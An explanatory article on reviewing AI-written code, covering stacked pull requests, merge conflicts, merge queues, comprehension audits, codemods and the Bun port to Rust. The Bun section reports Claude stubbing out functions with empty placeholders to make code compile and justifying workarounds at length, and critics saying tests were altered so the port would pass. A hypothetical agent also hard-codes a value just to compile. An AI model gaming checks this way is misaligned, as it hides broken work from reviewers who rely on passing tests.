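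GitHub users had to manage stacks manually. PSPDFKit's *How to Handle Stacked Pull Requests on GitHub* describes the method, in which the developer tells GitHub to compare branch B with branch A, and C with B. This works well until someone adds to A, and then the developer has to update B and C. Grossman (2025), in *[CI] Update Best Practices on Job Events for Stacked PRs*, warned developers of the compiler project LLVM that automated tests set up for ordinary pull requests could run twice on stacked ones, or not at all.

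Other tools took over some of this work. jjpr's *GitHub native pull request stacks* (2026) lists Graphite, ghstack, spr and Sapling among them. LogRocket reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, bought Graphite in December 2025 for more than $290 million.

GitHub began a private preview of its own stacked pull requests on 13 April 2026, according to InfoQ (2026), and opened it to the public on 30 July. On 6 October it made the feature generally available on every github.com plan, with a release to follow for companies that run GitHub on their own servers. Reviewers can see the stack without installing anything or opening another account. However, according to GitHub's documentation, all the branches must be in one repository. Outside contributors to open-source projects usually work in their own copies of the repository, so they can't use the feature in the normal way.

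### What changes when an agent builds the stack

Agents can do much of the work that made stacks tedious. GitHub provides them with instructions for creating and rebasing stacks, and demonstrates the process with a product search feature that would otherwise have been one change of 1,721 lines. Separate agents build four layers: the product data, the search service, the connection to a chat assistant and the display. When an automated reviewer finds two problems in the bottom layer, an agent fixes them and rebases the layers above to include the corrections. GitHub didn't measure whether people reviewed the stack any better than a single change.

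The agents in GitHub's example follow a plan from the start, although the title is about turning one giant pull request into a stack. Splitting finished code is harder to do well. An agent could divide the 728 lines of gift card code in minutes, perhaps with all the database code in the first change, the functions in the second, the web pages in the third and the tests last. Every diff would be short, but the reviewer of the second change would judge the functions without seeing what used them or how they were tested. Before the split, no one would have run the first change without the others.

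Authors can still make a good split after writing the code. The Linux kernel's guide to posting patches tells authors to look at their work in its final form and divide it sensibly, rather than send the history of how they wrote it. The divisions should be chosen by someone who understands the feature and can explain their order. An agent can then move the code and test each part. But nearly half of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said authors were now more often unable to explain their changes, and such authors are poorly placed to judge an agent's split.

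When a stack fails, agents also save work only for the author. An agent might rewrite C in five minutes, but the colleague who reviewed the old version has to start again. If an agent resolves a conflict during a rebase, someone should check the resolution too, because it may have altered code that a reviewer has already approved.

Stacking doesn't reduce the total amount to read either. In a small trial for LogRocket, a developer wrote a user registration feature in 29 lines, while Claude Code used 186 for the same requirements. The developer estimated that the longer version took eight to twelve minutes to review instead of about three, mostly because he had to decide whether all of it was necessary. That might be harder to decide if the 186 lines were split into four stacked changes that each looked reasonable.

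### Do stacks speed up review?

The main independent evidence is Belhouchette and colleagues' analysis of 29,580 chains in 15 repositories from OpenStack (cloud software), Wikimedia (which runs Wikipedia) and ONAP (telecoms network management). Most chains were short, with a median of two changes in 12 of the repositories. Chains became more common over time in ten repositories and less common in four.

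Belhouchette and colleagues report that chained changes took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as unchained changes of similar size. The figure hides large differences between projects. At ONAP, chaining made almost no difference for changes under 100 lines. At Wikimedia, small changes finished sooner in a chain and large ones much later:

| Changed lines | Median hours, in a chain | Median hours, alone |
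|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10–29 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 30–99 | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| 100–999 | 66.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 or more | 59.2 | 0.4 |

The last row makes a poor comparison. Half of the unchained changes of 1,000 lines or more were finished within 23 minutes, which suggests that many were automated or that nobody read them closely. Developers may also use chains for harder work, as Belhouchette and colleagues acknowledge.

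The study's measure of review time also makes chains look slower, because the clock starts when the author uploads a change. Suppose an agent finishes changes A, B and C together and a colleague reviews one a day. If the programmer uploads all three at once, C's recorded review time is three days. If she holds C back until B has merged, it is one day, but the feature is finished no sooner. The study therefore doesn't show that stacking delays features, but it does show that changes in a stack often wait for one another. One reviewer of a 17-change chain withheld approval with the comment "waiting for parent to be verified". At OpenStack, which tests each change again before merging it, the median gap between merging one change and the next was two to ten hours, depending on the repository. In the other two projects it was under an hour.

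Belhouchette and colleagues recommend that reviewers concentrate on the bottom change, because a difficult review there tends to go with difficult reviews further up (correlations of 0.43 to 0.61). This evidence is weak support for the advice. If early scrutiny saved work later, one might expect difficult reviews at the bottom to go with easier ones above. The correlations could also arise because a hard task makes every review in the chain longer. A better argument for reviewing A first is that an objection to it wastes less work if nobody has reviewed B and C yet.

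GitHub's own figures are more favourable. It says that repositories using stacks have seen a 9% increase in merged code compared with their peers since the public preview began, and that over two-thirds of the "top 1%" of repositories now use stacks and have improved their merge times by 5%. It doesn't explain how it chose the peers or what it ranked the repositories by. Teams that try a new feature early may already have been speeding up, and more merged code isn't necessarily a benefit when reviewers are short of time. The chief technology officer of TED says in the announcement of the public preview (GitHub, 2026) that stacks made reviews more accurate as well as faster, but GitHub selected the testimonials and gives no data on accuracy.

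None of these figures count defects. Belhouchette and colleagues' comment counts can't substitute for defect counts, because they write that chained changes at OpenStack received more comments on specific lines, but their table shows a lower median for chained changes in every size group.

In the nearest experiment, by di Biase and colleagues, splitting a change into two pull requests made no clear difference to the number of defects reviewers found. Moving between reviews may have slowed reviewers, though. Among those who found a second defect, reviewers with two pull requests took a median of 375 seconds to find it after the first, compared with 222 for those with one. Each group had only six people, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Still, a stack of three changes sends colleagues three review requests and spreads the discussion over three pages, so a reviewer who reads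 them on different days may have to work out the context each time.

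## What is missed when large work is split into small reviews?

Small reviews can miss problems that appear only when several changes are considered together. Two changes written at the same time may break each other, and a later change may break something that older code relies on. Reviewers may never question the design as a whole, and duplicate code may slowly build up. Testing the combined code catches many conflicts between simultaneous changes, but it is much less effective at catching design problems and duplication, which people usually have to notice themselves.

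### Two changes that break each other

In a semantic conflict, two changes merge without a textual clash but break the program when combined. Suppose one programmer at the online shop makes the delivery fee depend on the customer's country, while another adds a gift page that shows the price including delivery. Both start from the same version of the code:

```diff
 # Change A, in delivery.py
-def delivery_fee(order):
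+def delivery_fee(order, country):

 # Change B, in gifts.py
+def gift_total(order):
+    return order.total() + delivery_fee(order)
```

A also updates every existing call to `delivery_fee`, and B includes a test of `gift_total`. Each change passes its tests and looks right to its reviewer. Git merges them without conflict because they edit different files. But B's call to `delivery_fee` doesn't supply a country, so the gift page crashes and B's test now fails.

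Two changes can also combine to cause an error that is harder to notice than a crash. Suppose change A makes delivery free for members and change B adds express delivery at twice the normal fee. Members now get express delivery free, because twice zero is zero. No test fails unless someone thought to test a member ordering express delivery.

### How often do clean merges fail?

Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, examined nine months of code changes to Uber's Android and iOS apps. They counted a "real conflict" when a change and the changes ahead of it worked separately but failed to build or failed a test when combined. The chance of a real conflict was 5% when two changes to the same part of the code were in progress, and 40% when there were 16.

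The definition doesn't mention textual conflicts, but presumably excludes them, since Git can't combine patches that have them. The figures also don't separate failed builds from failed tests. The rise from 5% to 40% is no more than one would expect from the number of changes. If each of 15 earlier changes had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with the newest one, at least one would conflict 54% of the time.

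Splitting work creates more pairs of changes that can clash, but each pair contains less code, so clashes could become more or less common overall. Small changes should reduce clashes if they merge sooner. At Uber, changes based on a version of the code that was one to ten hours old had a 10 to 20% chance of breaking the main branch.

Two studies of agent-written changes measured only textual conflicts, which Git reports automatically. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent-written pull requests and found conflicts in about 28%. The rate ranged from 15% for GitHub Copilot to 32% for OpenAI's Codex, which wrote more than two-thirds of the sample. The sample includes only unmerged pull requests, whether open or closed, so the rate for all agent-written changes may be quite different. They also did not compare agent-written changes with human-written ones.

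Ogenrwot and Businge recommend controlling the size of changes to reduce conflicts, but their figures give limited support for the usual limits. The conflict rate rose from about 10% for changes of around two lines to nearly 30% at 25 lines, levelled off at 32 to 33% between 46 and 185 lines, then fell slightly. A 400-line limit would therefore hardly lower the conflict rate. If an author split a 185-line change into seven pieces and each had the usual rate for its size, about two of the seven would conflict. Splitting the change would produce more conflicts, though they might be easier to resolve.

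Agents often work on the same code at the same time. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) found that 79% of agent-written pull requests in 2,807 popular repositories were open at the same time as another. They tried merging 716 such pairs and found textual conflicts in 20% of pairs by the same agent and 42% of pairs by different agents. Pairs by different agents made up only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs.

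In 15% of the conflicts, both changes had created the same file with different contents. Git detected these only because the file names matched. If two agents write the same function in files with different names, Git keeps both.

Reviewers have trouble predicting what a merge will do when many changes are in progress. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said the rate of change made it "very difficult to know the interdependencies". Another said their team had several interdependent changes open at once, so nobody could know the effect of merging any of them. These are only two accounts, and the survey did not measure how common the problem was.

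### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A change can also break code that was already there when its author started. Suppose the shop adds emailed receipts, and the reviewer asks whether an order can have more than one payment. The author correctly says no, and the receipt code reads only the first payment. Two months later, another change lets customers pay for part of an order with a gift card and the rest by bank card. Their receipts leave out the bank card payment.

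The reviewer of the gift card change doesn't see the receipt code in the diff, and the earlier question is in a review that closed months ago. A larger gift card change would have hidden the problem too. Splitting matters when both parts belong to the same project, because one reviewer might have seen them together in a single change.

Newman and colleagues heard of a similar case, in which an AI-written change fixed one problem but would have spoiled mail viewing for nearly everyone. The team realised this only after merging the change. In their survey, 40% of respondents said that subtly incorrect code had become more common since AI-assisted authoring began, while 26% said it had become less common.

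The receipt's author could have written the assumption into the code:

```python
assert len(order.payments) == 1
```

An order with two payments would then cause an error instead of a wrong receipt. This helps only if the author recognised the assumption and a test covers such an order before a customer places one.

### Designs that no review questions

Suppose a shop adds gift cards, starting with a database table that stores each card's current balance. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with it. The second change subtracts payments from the balance, the third adds a column for the latest refund, and the fourth adds a column for expired money. Each change fits the code before it. A reviewer would have to look at all four together to see that the shop should have recorded every transaction and calculated the balance from those records. By then, the shop would have to rewrite four approved changes.

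Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, makes the same objection to splitting a 40,000-line change into 4,000 diffs of ten lines. A reviewer could read every diff and still not know whether the whole change was the right one to make. Bristowe works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, and thinks automated checks should do much of the reviewing. However, the shop's checks could all pass despite the poor table design, and he accepts that people still need to recognise a wrong approach.

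Reviewers may say little about design even when a change clearly affects it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study of changes that significantly altered how a program was divided into modules. Developers discussed the effect on the architecture in only about a third of cases.

Authors and reviewers may also be discussing design less before the code is written. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 44% of respondents agreed that authors now talked to them less about design in advance, and 20% disagreed. (These figures are from the paper's table. The text gives 56% and 15%, which the table lists for a different question.) Interviewees explained that agents make it easy to build a design and see whether it works. A reviewer may therefore first see the design in the code, and will see it only in pieces if the code is split into small reviews.

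Some changes merge too quickly for much discussion. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, reports that 58% of the merged agent-written pull requests in a set of popular repositories merged within six minutes of opening. Some developers may have read the code before opening the pull request, but their colleagues had little chance to object.

### Duplicates and copied patterns

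A diff shows a new function but not an existing one that does the same job. Suppose agents working on a shop's code write three functions for rounding prices, in three changes a week apart. Each function is ten lines long and correct. When the shop later changes its rounding rule, a programmer updates only one of them, and the other two still use the old rule. A reviewer who had seen all three in one diff would probably have asked for a single function.

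Reviewers who know the code can sometimes supply context that is missing from the diff. Farrag used a program to check 92,042 review comments on agent-written pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The odds of a comment doing this were 35% higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in a repository, which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%. Comments on human-written changes showed a similar pattern.

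The true share is probably higher, because the program missed many references. It also can't show how many duplicates reviewers failed to notice. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 27% of respondents said that at least half the time they came across code that repeated existing functionality. More thought this had become more common (39%) than less common (26%), but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

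One interviewee said that language models copy the patterns they find, including bad ones. This could gradually change a code base even if every change looks consistent with the code around it. Each copy of a bad pattern makes it look more like the team's usual style to the next agent and reviewer. Teams can enforce some rules with automatic checks, such as allowing only one file to round prices, but someone has to notice the bad pattern first.

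### Testing the changes together

Merge queues prevent many semantic conflicts by testing each approved change together with those ahead of it. The simplest kind handles one change at a time. After A had merged, it would test B on the new main branch and reject it because `gift_total` no longer worked. B's author would then add the country. But Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 changes arrived in a day and each took 30 minutes to test, the last would wait more than 20 days in such a queue.

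Uber's system, SubmitQueue, saves time by testing later changes before it has the results for earlier ones. Suppose A, B and a third change, C, are waiting in that order, and each has a 90% chance of passing:

| Code to test | When the queue needs the result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Main + A | Always | 100% |
| Main + A + B | If A passes | 90% |
| Main + B | If A fails | 10% |
| Main + A + B + C | If A and B pass | 81% |
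| Main + A + C | If A passes and B fails | 9% |
| Main + B + C | If A fails and B passes | 9% |
| Main + C | If A and B fail | 1% |

The queue will need only three of these seven results, but no one can be sure in advance which three. With $n$ changes there are $2^n - 1$ combinations, or 1,023 for ten changes. SubmitQueue predicts how likely each change is to pass and runs the tests it is most likely to need, several at a time. It also identifies changes that affect unrelated parts of the code, so that they don't have to wait for each other. A change merges only after its build and tests pass.

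Guessing ahead uses a lot of computing power. Juloori, Lin and colleagues estimate in *CI at Scale* (2025) that SubmitQueue used to abandon 40 to 65% of its test runs because newly arrived changes altered its priorities. Small changes also had to wait behind large ones, since a large change may affect so much code that nearly every later change conflicts with it.

Uber now lets a small change overtake a large one if the small one's tests give the same result with and without the large one. To do this more often, it predicts how long the tests will take. It also stopped running tests whose results it was unlikely to need. Together, these improvements cut the computing resources used for testing by about half and the longest waits by about a third.

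A merge queue can't catch problems that its tests don't check for, such as the shop's free express delivery. Before one launch of Uber's app for riders, hundreds of changes that had each passed their tests individually merged within minutes of one another. Together they made the app perform much worse, and engineers spent hours finding the ones responsible. A queue would have prevented this only if one of its tests had measured performance.

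Integration tests, which run several parts of a program together, can cover more of these cases. For example, a test could pay for an order with both a gift card and a bank card, then check the receipt. But someone has to think of that combination, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each new feature. An agent that writes both the code and its tests may build the same wrong assumption into both.

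### Reviewing the design and the finished feature

The easiest time to question a design is before anyone builds on it. An engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that he asked his team to write a plan explaining the design and the reasons for it, and to keep the plan with the change. In the survey, 36% of respondents had given reviewers more context about an author's intentions and decisions, or had seen someone else do so, and 26% of all respondents ranked this among the two most helpful strategies they knew.

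A working prototype may reveal problems that nobody would have found by planning. Agents can build prototypes quickly, so a team could ask an agent for a rough version, discuss it, and then discard it before starting on the changes they intend to merge.

A tracking document can help reviewers during the work by listing the changes that make up a feature, which of them have merged, and the assumptions behind each one. If the shop's document noted that receipts were designed for one payment per order, the reviewer of the gift card change would know to check the receipts. However, someone has to recognise each assumption and keep the list up to date. Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that AI-generated material tended to become outdated as the code changed. One found that agents sometimes treated incidental decisions in the documentation as strict rules, which caused more trouble than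 having no documentation.

The shop could also review the whole feature just before turning on its feature flag. The reviewer would try the feature, follow a payment through the code and compare the result with the plan. They might also notice harm that someone has deliberately spread over several changes. But the reviewer would have about 900 lines to consider, and may be reluctant to ask for a redesign of code that colleagues have already approved. None of the studies above tested whether a final review finds what the smaller reviews missed.

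### Asking people to explain the whole

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, designed for the leading AI companies, to check whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, however many reviews it went through. An audit covers a "contribution", which they define by its purpose and effect. A contribution, such as a new training method, could include hundreds of commits and many pull requests.

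Auditors who had no part in the contribution study its code and records, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. The meeting is like a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why it was designed that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. The contributors may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

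For every important aspect of the work, at least one person must answer questions about it adequately and must have understood it when the work was approved. No one has to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the field already knows. For example, an auditor at the online shop might ask what a receipt shows when a customer uses two payment methods, and a team that had approved every small diff might still be unable to answer.

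The audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its right to release software, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a failure, partly so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

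Auditors would examine only a sample of contributions. If a share $p$ would fail and the auditors choose $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. One failure shows that the company has a problem, but it doesn't identify the other contributions that nobody understands.

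Comprehension audits are still only a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has real-world experience with them and that the grading criteria are immature. Their two worked examples are fictional, written by an AI model and edited by the researchers. They do cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to employees', but neither has committed to having the evaluators test what its staff understand.

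The proposed pilot would involve at least 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of the company's. It would test whether auditors agree on their grades and whether the process is practical. If the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether that was because the staff understood their work or because the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

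Even a reliable audit would test understanding rather than correctness. A team can explain a poor design clearly, and it may not know that another team merged a conflicting change that morning. Each audit takes 45 hours, so most software teams could audit only their most important work, if any. Bodkin and colleagues leave adapting the audits to ordinary software engineering for future research.

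## When can the transformation be reviewed instead of its output?

If a program makes the same edit in 10,000 places, a reviewer can check the program, the conditions under which it acts and a sample of its output instead of reading every edit. This works best when the program follows fixed rules, because the reviewer can then predict every edit. When a language model writes the edits, one instruction may produce different code in different places, so approving the instruction doesn't ensure that each edit is correct.

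A codemod is a program that edits code across many files. A deterministic codemod applies fixed rules, and an AI-generated one relies on a language model.

### Reviewing a rule

Suppose the online shop wants delivery fees to depend on the customer's country, as in the earlier example, and its warehouse software calls `delivery_fee` in hundreds of places. The warehouse software is in C. Coccinelle, a tool that Linux kernel developers use to edit C code, could add the country everywhere with a short rule known as a semantic patch:

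```text
@@
expression E;
@@
- delivery_fee(E)
+ delivery_fee(E, E->country)
```

The part between the `@@` marks lets `E` stand for any expression. The minus and plus lines work as in a diff, and `E->country` is C's way of writing "the country stored in E". Coccinelle matches the structure of the code rather than its text, so spaces and line breaks make no difference. At most sites the result is what the shop wants:

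```diff
-fee = delivery_fee(order);
+fee = delivery_fee(order, order->country);
```

At this site it is wrong:

```diff
-fee = delivery_fee(next_order(queue));
+fee = delivery_fee(next_order(queue), next_order(queue)->country);
```

The function `next_order` takes an order off the queue and returns it. The new line compiles, but it calls the function twice, so the program combines the contents of one order with the country of another.

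A reviewer might miss that edit among hundreds but could find a clue in the rule, where `E` appears once on the minus line and twice on the plus line. The author can replace `expression E` with `identifier E`, which matches only a plain variable name. Coccinelle then leaves the queue call unchanged. That call now has too few arguments, so the compiler reports it and a programmer can fix it by hand.

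Other errors don't show in the rule. If someone in France sends a gift to Spain, `order->country` might hold the buyer's country, and the shop would charge the wrong fee. Only a reviewer who knows how the shop stores gift orders would think of this. She should therefore check the rule, some real sites, and the sites that the rule skipped. She can also run the rule again and compare the result with the submitted change. Any difference is a manual edit and needs an ordinary review.

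### Google's large-scale changes

Google's infrastructure teams routinely replace hundreds of thousands of uses of an old function or type. According to Sourcegraph's *Large-scale code changes*, one replacement of a C++ pointer type touched more than 500,000 references. Google's largest series of changes deleted over a billion lines in three days. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, explains why the teams don't merge such large edits all at once. The version control system may not be able to handle so many files, other programmers will have altered some of them in the meantime, and it is very hard to find what caused a test to fail in a change of 10,000 files.

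The author first writes a short document giving the reason for the change, the number of pieces it will need and answers to questions from engineers who have never heard of it. The owners of the code being replaced review the plan, which then goes to a committee of about a dozen people. The committee approves nearly everything. Wright says it has rejected outright only dangerous changes and those of very little value, such as switching from British to American spelling.

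Wright's example of a dangerous change is replacing every `NULL` in C++ with `nullptr`. Both mean "no object", but `NULL` can also count as the number zero. If a program has two functions called `find`, one that takes a number and one that takes a pointer, the replacement can change which of them runs. This is probably the committee's reason, though Wright doesn't state it. He adds that the committee has become more willing to approve changes as Google has gained experience and the cost has fallen.

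Once the committee agrees, a tool generates the edits. Google's rule of thumb is that learning to use these tools becomes worthwhile at about 500 edits. The author can also run the tool again when colleagues add new uses of the old function before the work is finished. A formatting program makes the results look like code a person wrote.

Another program, Rosie, splits the edits into pieces called shards, following project and ownership boundaries. Each shard must be able to merge without the others. Rosie runs every test that depends on the changed files, even indirectly, usually fewer than 1,000 out of millions. It ignores tests that have recently failed at random, because Google's engineers trust a generated edit more than an unreliable test. Wright accepts that this could miss a real fault but says it rarely does.

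Rosie can send each shard to the owners of the code it touches. Wright admits that owners came to trust the infrastructure teams too much and often gave these changes only a cursory look. Google now asks owners to review a change only when it needs their knowledge of the code. A "global approver", who may approve changes anywhere in the code base, handles the rest. This person knows the language or library well and learns from the author which edits to expect. A tool then approves the shards that fit the expected pattern, and the approver reads only the others, such as those with unusual edits caused by a merge conflict. Google merges thousands of changes a day with this system. Owners can appeal to the committee but have no veto.

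Shards are often small enough to meet a size limit, but their owners still gave repeated copies of the same edit only cursory reviews. This suggests that limiting size doesn't ensure careful review. Splitting a large change makes it easier to test and merge, but the quality of the review depends on one person understanding the pattern.

Wright gives no count of the faults that got through, so the evidence for the process is Google's experience with it. The process also suits Google's edits, most of which barely affect a program's behaviour. If a test passes before such an edit and fails afterwards, something is probably wrong. When a change is meant to alter behaviour, some tests should fail, and someone has to work out which failures are expected.

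### When a language model writes each edit

Google's approver can leave most shards to a tool because she knows what a correct edit looks like, but a language model's edits follow no such pattern. Suppose the shop tells an agent to pass the delivery country in every call to `delivery_fee`. At most sites the agent writes `order->country`. At the gift site it may find and use the recipient's address, which is a better edit than the Coccinelle rule could make. At a third site, where the surrounding function has no order available, it may fill in `"DE"` to make the code compile, and every customer served by that function will pay the German rate. A reviewer who approved the instruction and saw the first two edits would have no reason to expect the third.

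To approve edits she hasn't seen, the reviewer has to be able to predict them. She couldn't do that even if the model always returned the same code for the same file, because the next file has different surroundings and may get a different edit.

Adams and colleagues report that Meta, too, can approve a deterministic codemod once, as a whole, but assesses AI-generated edits diff by diff. Meta's AI tool for bulk edits, RACER, works from "runbooks", prepared prompts for tasks such as removing unused code or moving to a new framework. At the time of the study, Meta was merging about 3,000 RACER diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions. People revised the rest, so a good runbook far from guarantees a good edit, although some of the revisions may have been matters of taste.

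A team can often avoid the problem by asking the agent to write a rule instead of the edits. The reviewer then checks a few lines of Coccinelle, which determine the edits whichever model wrote them. Suppose the rule covers 9,700 of 10,000 sites. The agent can edit the other 300 one at a time, and people can review those edits in the usual way. That is still a lot of reading, but a team could finish it in a few days.

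### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a reviewer reads 300 of the 10,000 edits, chosen at random, and finds no faults. As with comprehension audits, if a share $p$ of all the edits is faulty, the chance of a clean sample is about $(1-p)^{300}$. If 100 of the 10,000 edits were faulty, $p$ would be 1% and that chance would be about 4.9%. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the faulty share.

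A shortcut called the rule of three gives the bound for any clean sample of $n$ edits. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$:

| Edits read, with no faults | 95% upper bound | Most faults consistent with it, in 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
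| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true bounds in the lower rows are slightly better, because the reviewer has read a sizeable part of the total. But to rule out even a single fault with the same confidence, she would have to read 9,500 edits. A sample can show that a codemod isn't badly wrong, but not that a particular edit is right, so she should read the edit to the shop's payment code anyway.

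The calculation also assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. In di Biase and colleagues' experiment, reviewers found 44% of the planted defects. If she does no better, the bound rises from 1% to about 2.3%, or 230 edits. Repetitive edits may be easier to judge than the code in that experiment, but they are also more boring, so she may miss more faults.

The bound holds if she picks single edits at random, even when the faults are close together, but it may not hold if she saves time by reading ten whole shards of 30 edits each. For example, one project might have its own function called `delivery_fee`, which would make every edit in its shard wrong. When faults affect whole shards, she has in effect checked ten things instead of 300, and the bound is about 26%, or 2,600 edits.

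A random sample is also poor at finding rare types of call site. If 20 of the 10,000 calls take their order straight from a queue, a sample of 300 has a 54% chance of missing all 20. Sorting the edits by form would group those 20 together, and she could read one from each group. Google's global approvers do something similar when they read the exceptions and let a tool approve the expected edits. No sample of edits contains the calls that the codemod should have changed but didn't, so she has to search for those separately.

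If the sample contains a fault and a deterministic rule made the edits, the author can easily find every site of the same form, correct the rule and run it again, and the reviewer then draws a new sample. If a model made the edits, one fault may be little help in finding the others. The bound also applies only to the batch the reviewer sampled, so edits made with a new version of the model or a reworded instruction need a fresh sample.

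### A port of half a million lines

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner and Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. The translation followed no fixed rule, and its diff was too long for anyone to read in full. Translating the 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, took 11 days, would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, the fastest pace that Smart Bear recommends, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read the added lines, roughly a working year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he had good reason to want the port to succeed.

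Many of Bun's crashes came from using memory after the program had released it, or from releasing it twice. Zig leaves it to the programmer to avoid these errors, whereas Rust's compiler rejects most code that contains them. Sumner decided against translating Bun gradually because this would have required temporary code that he might never remove. Small changes would have been hard to judge anyway, since none of the new code worked when Claude first finished writing it.

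The closest thing to a rule was a guide that matched patterns in Zig with patterns in Rust. Sumner worked it out with Claude in about three hours. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that it was 600 lines long. A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. Sumner tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

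When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner corrected the instructions instead of the code. For example, when Claude was asked to make everything compile, it replaced some functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says the problem stopped within hours. This is close to reviewing a transformation, because he used faults in the output to fix the process that produced it. A codemod's author, though, could have rerun the corrected rule and known exactly what it would do.

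The main check was Bun's test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once the suite passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics complained that some had been altered so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, since altering a test is neither skipping nor deleting it. The tests defined what counted as a correct port, so changes to them deserved the closest review.

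Sumner also read a lot of the Rust next to the original Zig and checked whether the reviewing copies were catching differences. He doesn't say how much he read or how he chose it, so the sampling arithmetic can't be applied to his reading.

### What people found after the merge

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one of them, simplified:

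```text
Zig:   assert(graph.insert(file) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(graph.insert(file) == expected);
```

Zig runs the code inside `assert` in every build, but Rust omits `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from release builds. Bun's release builds therefore stopped adding the file to the graph used to reload pages during development, which broke some projects, though debug builds worked correctly. The mistake resembles the one in the Coccinelle rule. Replacing `assert` with `debug_assert!` is fine at most sites but wrong where the code inside does something the program needs. Anyone who knew of this difference between Zig and Rust could have searched for all such sites without reading the rest of the port.

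Another fault was even easier to search for. Claude had set the size of a block of memory to a number that a comment marked as a placeholder. The placeholder lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached that limit.

Reading a random sample of files would have been a poor substitute for these searches. If the 19 faults were in 19 different files, a sample of 100 files would have contained about one fault, and the reviewer would still have had to notice it.

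The port also fell short of the memory safety that was its purpose. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" to allow operations that the compiler can't check. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 such blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. It also found functions that were declared safe but weren't, which is worse, because programmers rely on that declaration. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a public report of one such function from the same month. Bun's tests had all passed before the merge, but tests of a program's behaviour aren't designed to establish that no sequence of calls can corrupt its memory.

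Still, the port fixed memory problems. In one of Sumner's tests, the old version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory after 2,000 builds of the same project, and the new version used 0.6. Prisma, which runs programs on Bun, tested both versions with a script that had exposed a memory leak. The old version passed 900 mebibytes (MiB) after about 96 rounds, while the new version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the port since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of the port's source files inside the Claude Code program. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch.

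The first stable release followed on 20 August. Its announcement, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), claimed fixes for more than 2,900 issues. Version 1.4.1 fixed another 202, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) listed 166 more in October. These totals don't separate faults that the port caused from older ones, so they can't show how good the port was. The figure of 19 can't either, because it counts only the faults found before most users had the new version.

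Gergely thinks other teams could repeat the exercise if they have an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. A port also has the advantage of an old program that defines the correct output, which a million lines of new features would lack. If the two versions produce different outputs for the same input, someone can investigate, even if nobody has read the code.

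Bun's everyday development now relies heavily on agents too. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted 15,800 commits by the project's main bot in one month, compared with 790 by Sumner. More than 5,000 pull requests were open. Piirainen is a disappointed user who wrote before version 1.4 came out, but he quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". When these pull requests add new behaviour, the team has no rule to approve and no Zig original to check them against.

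## What happens when bots send many small changes?

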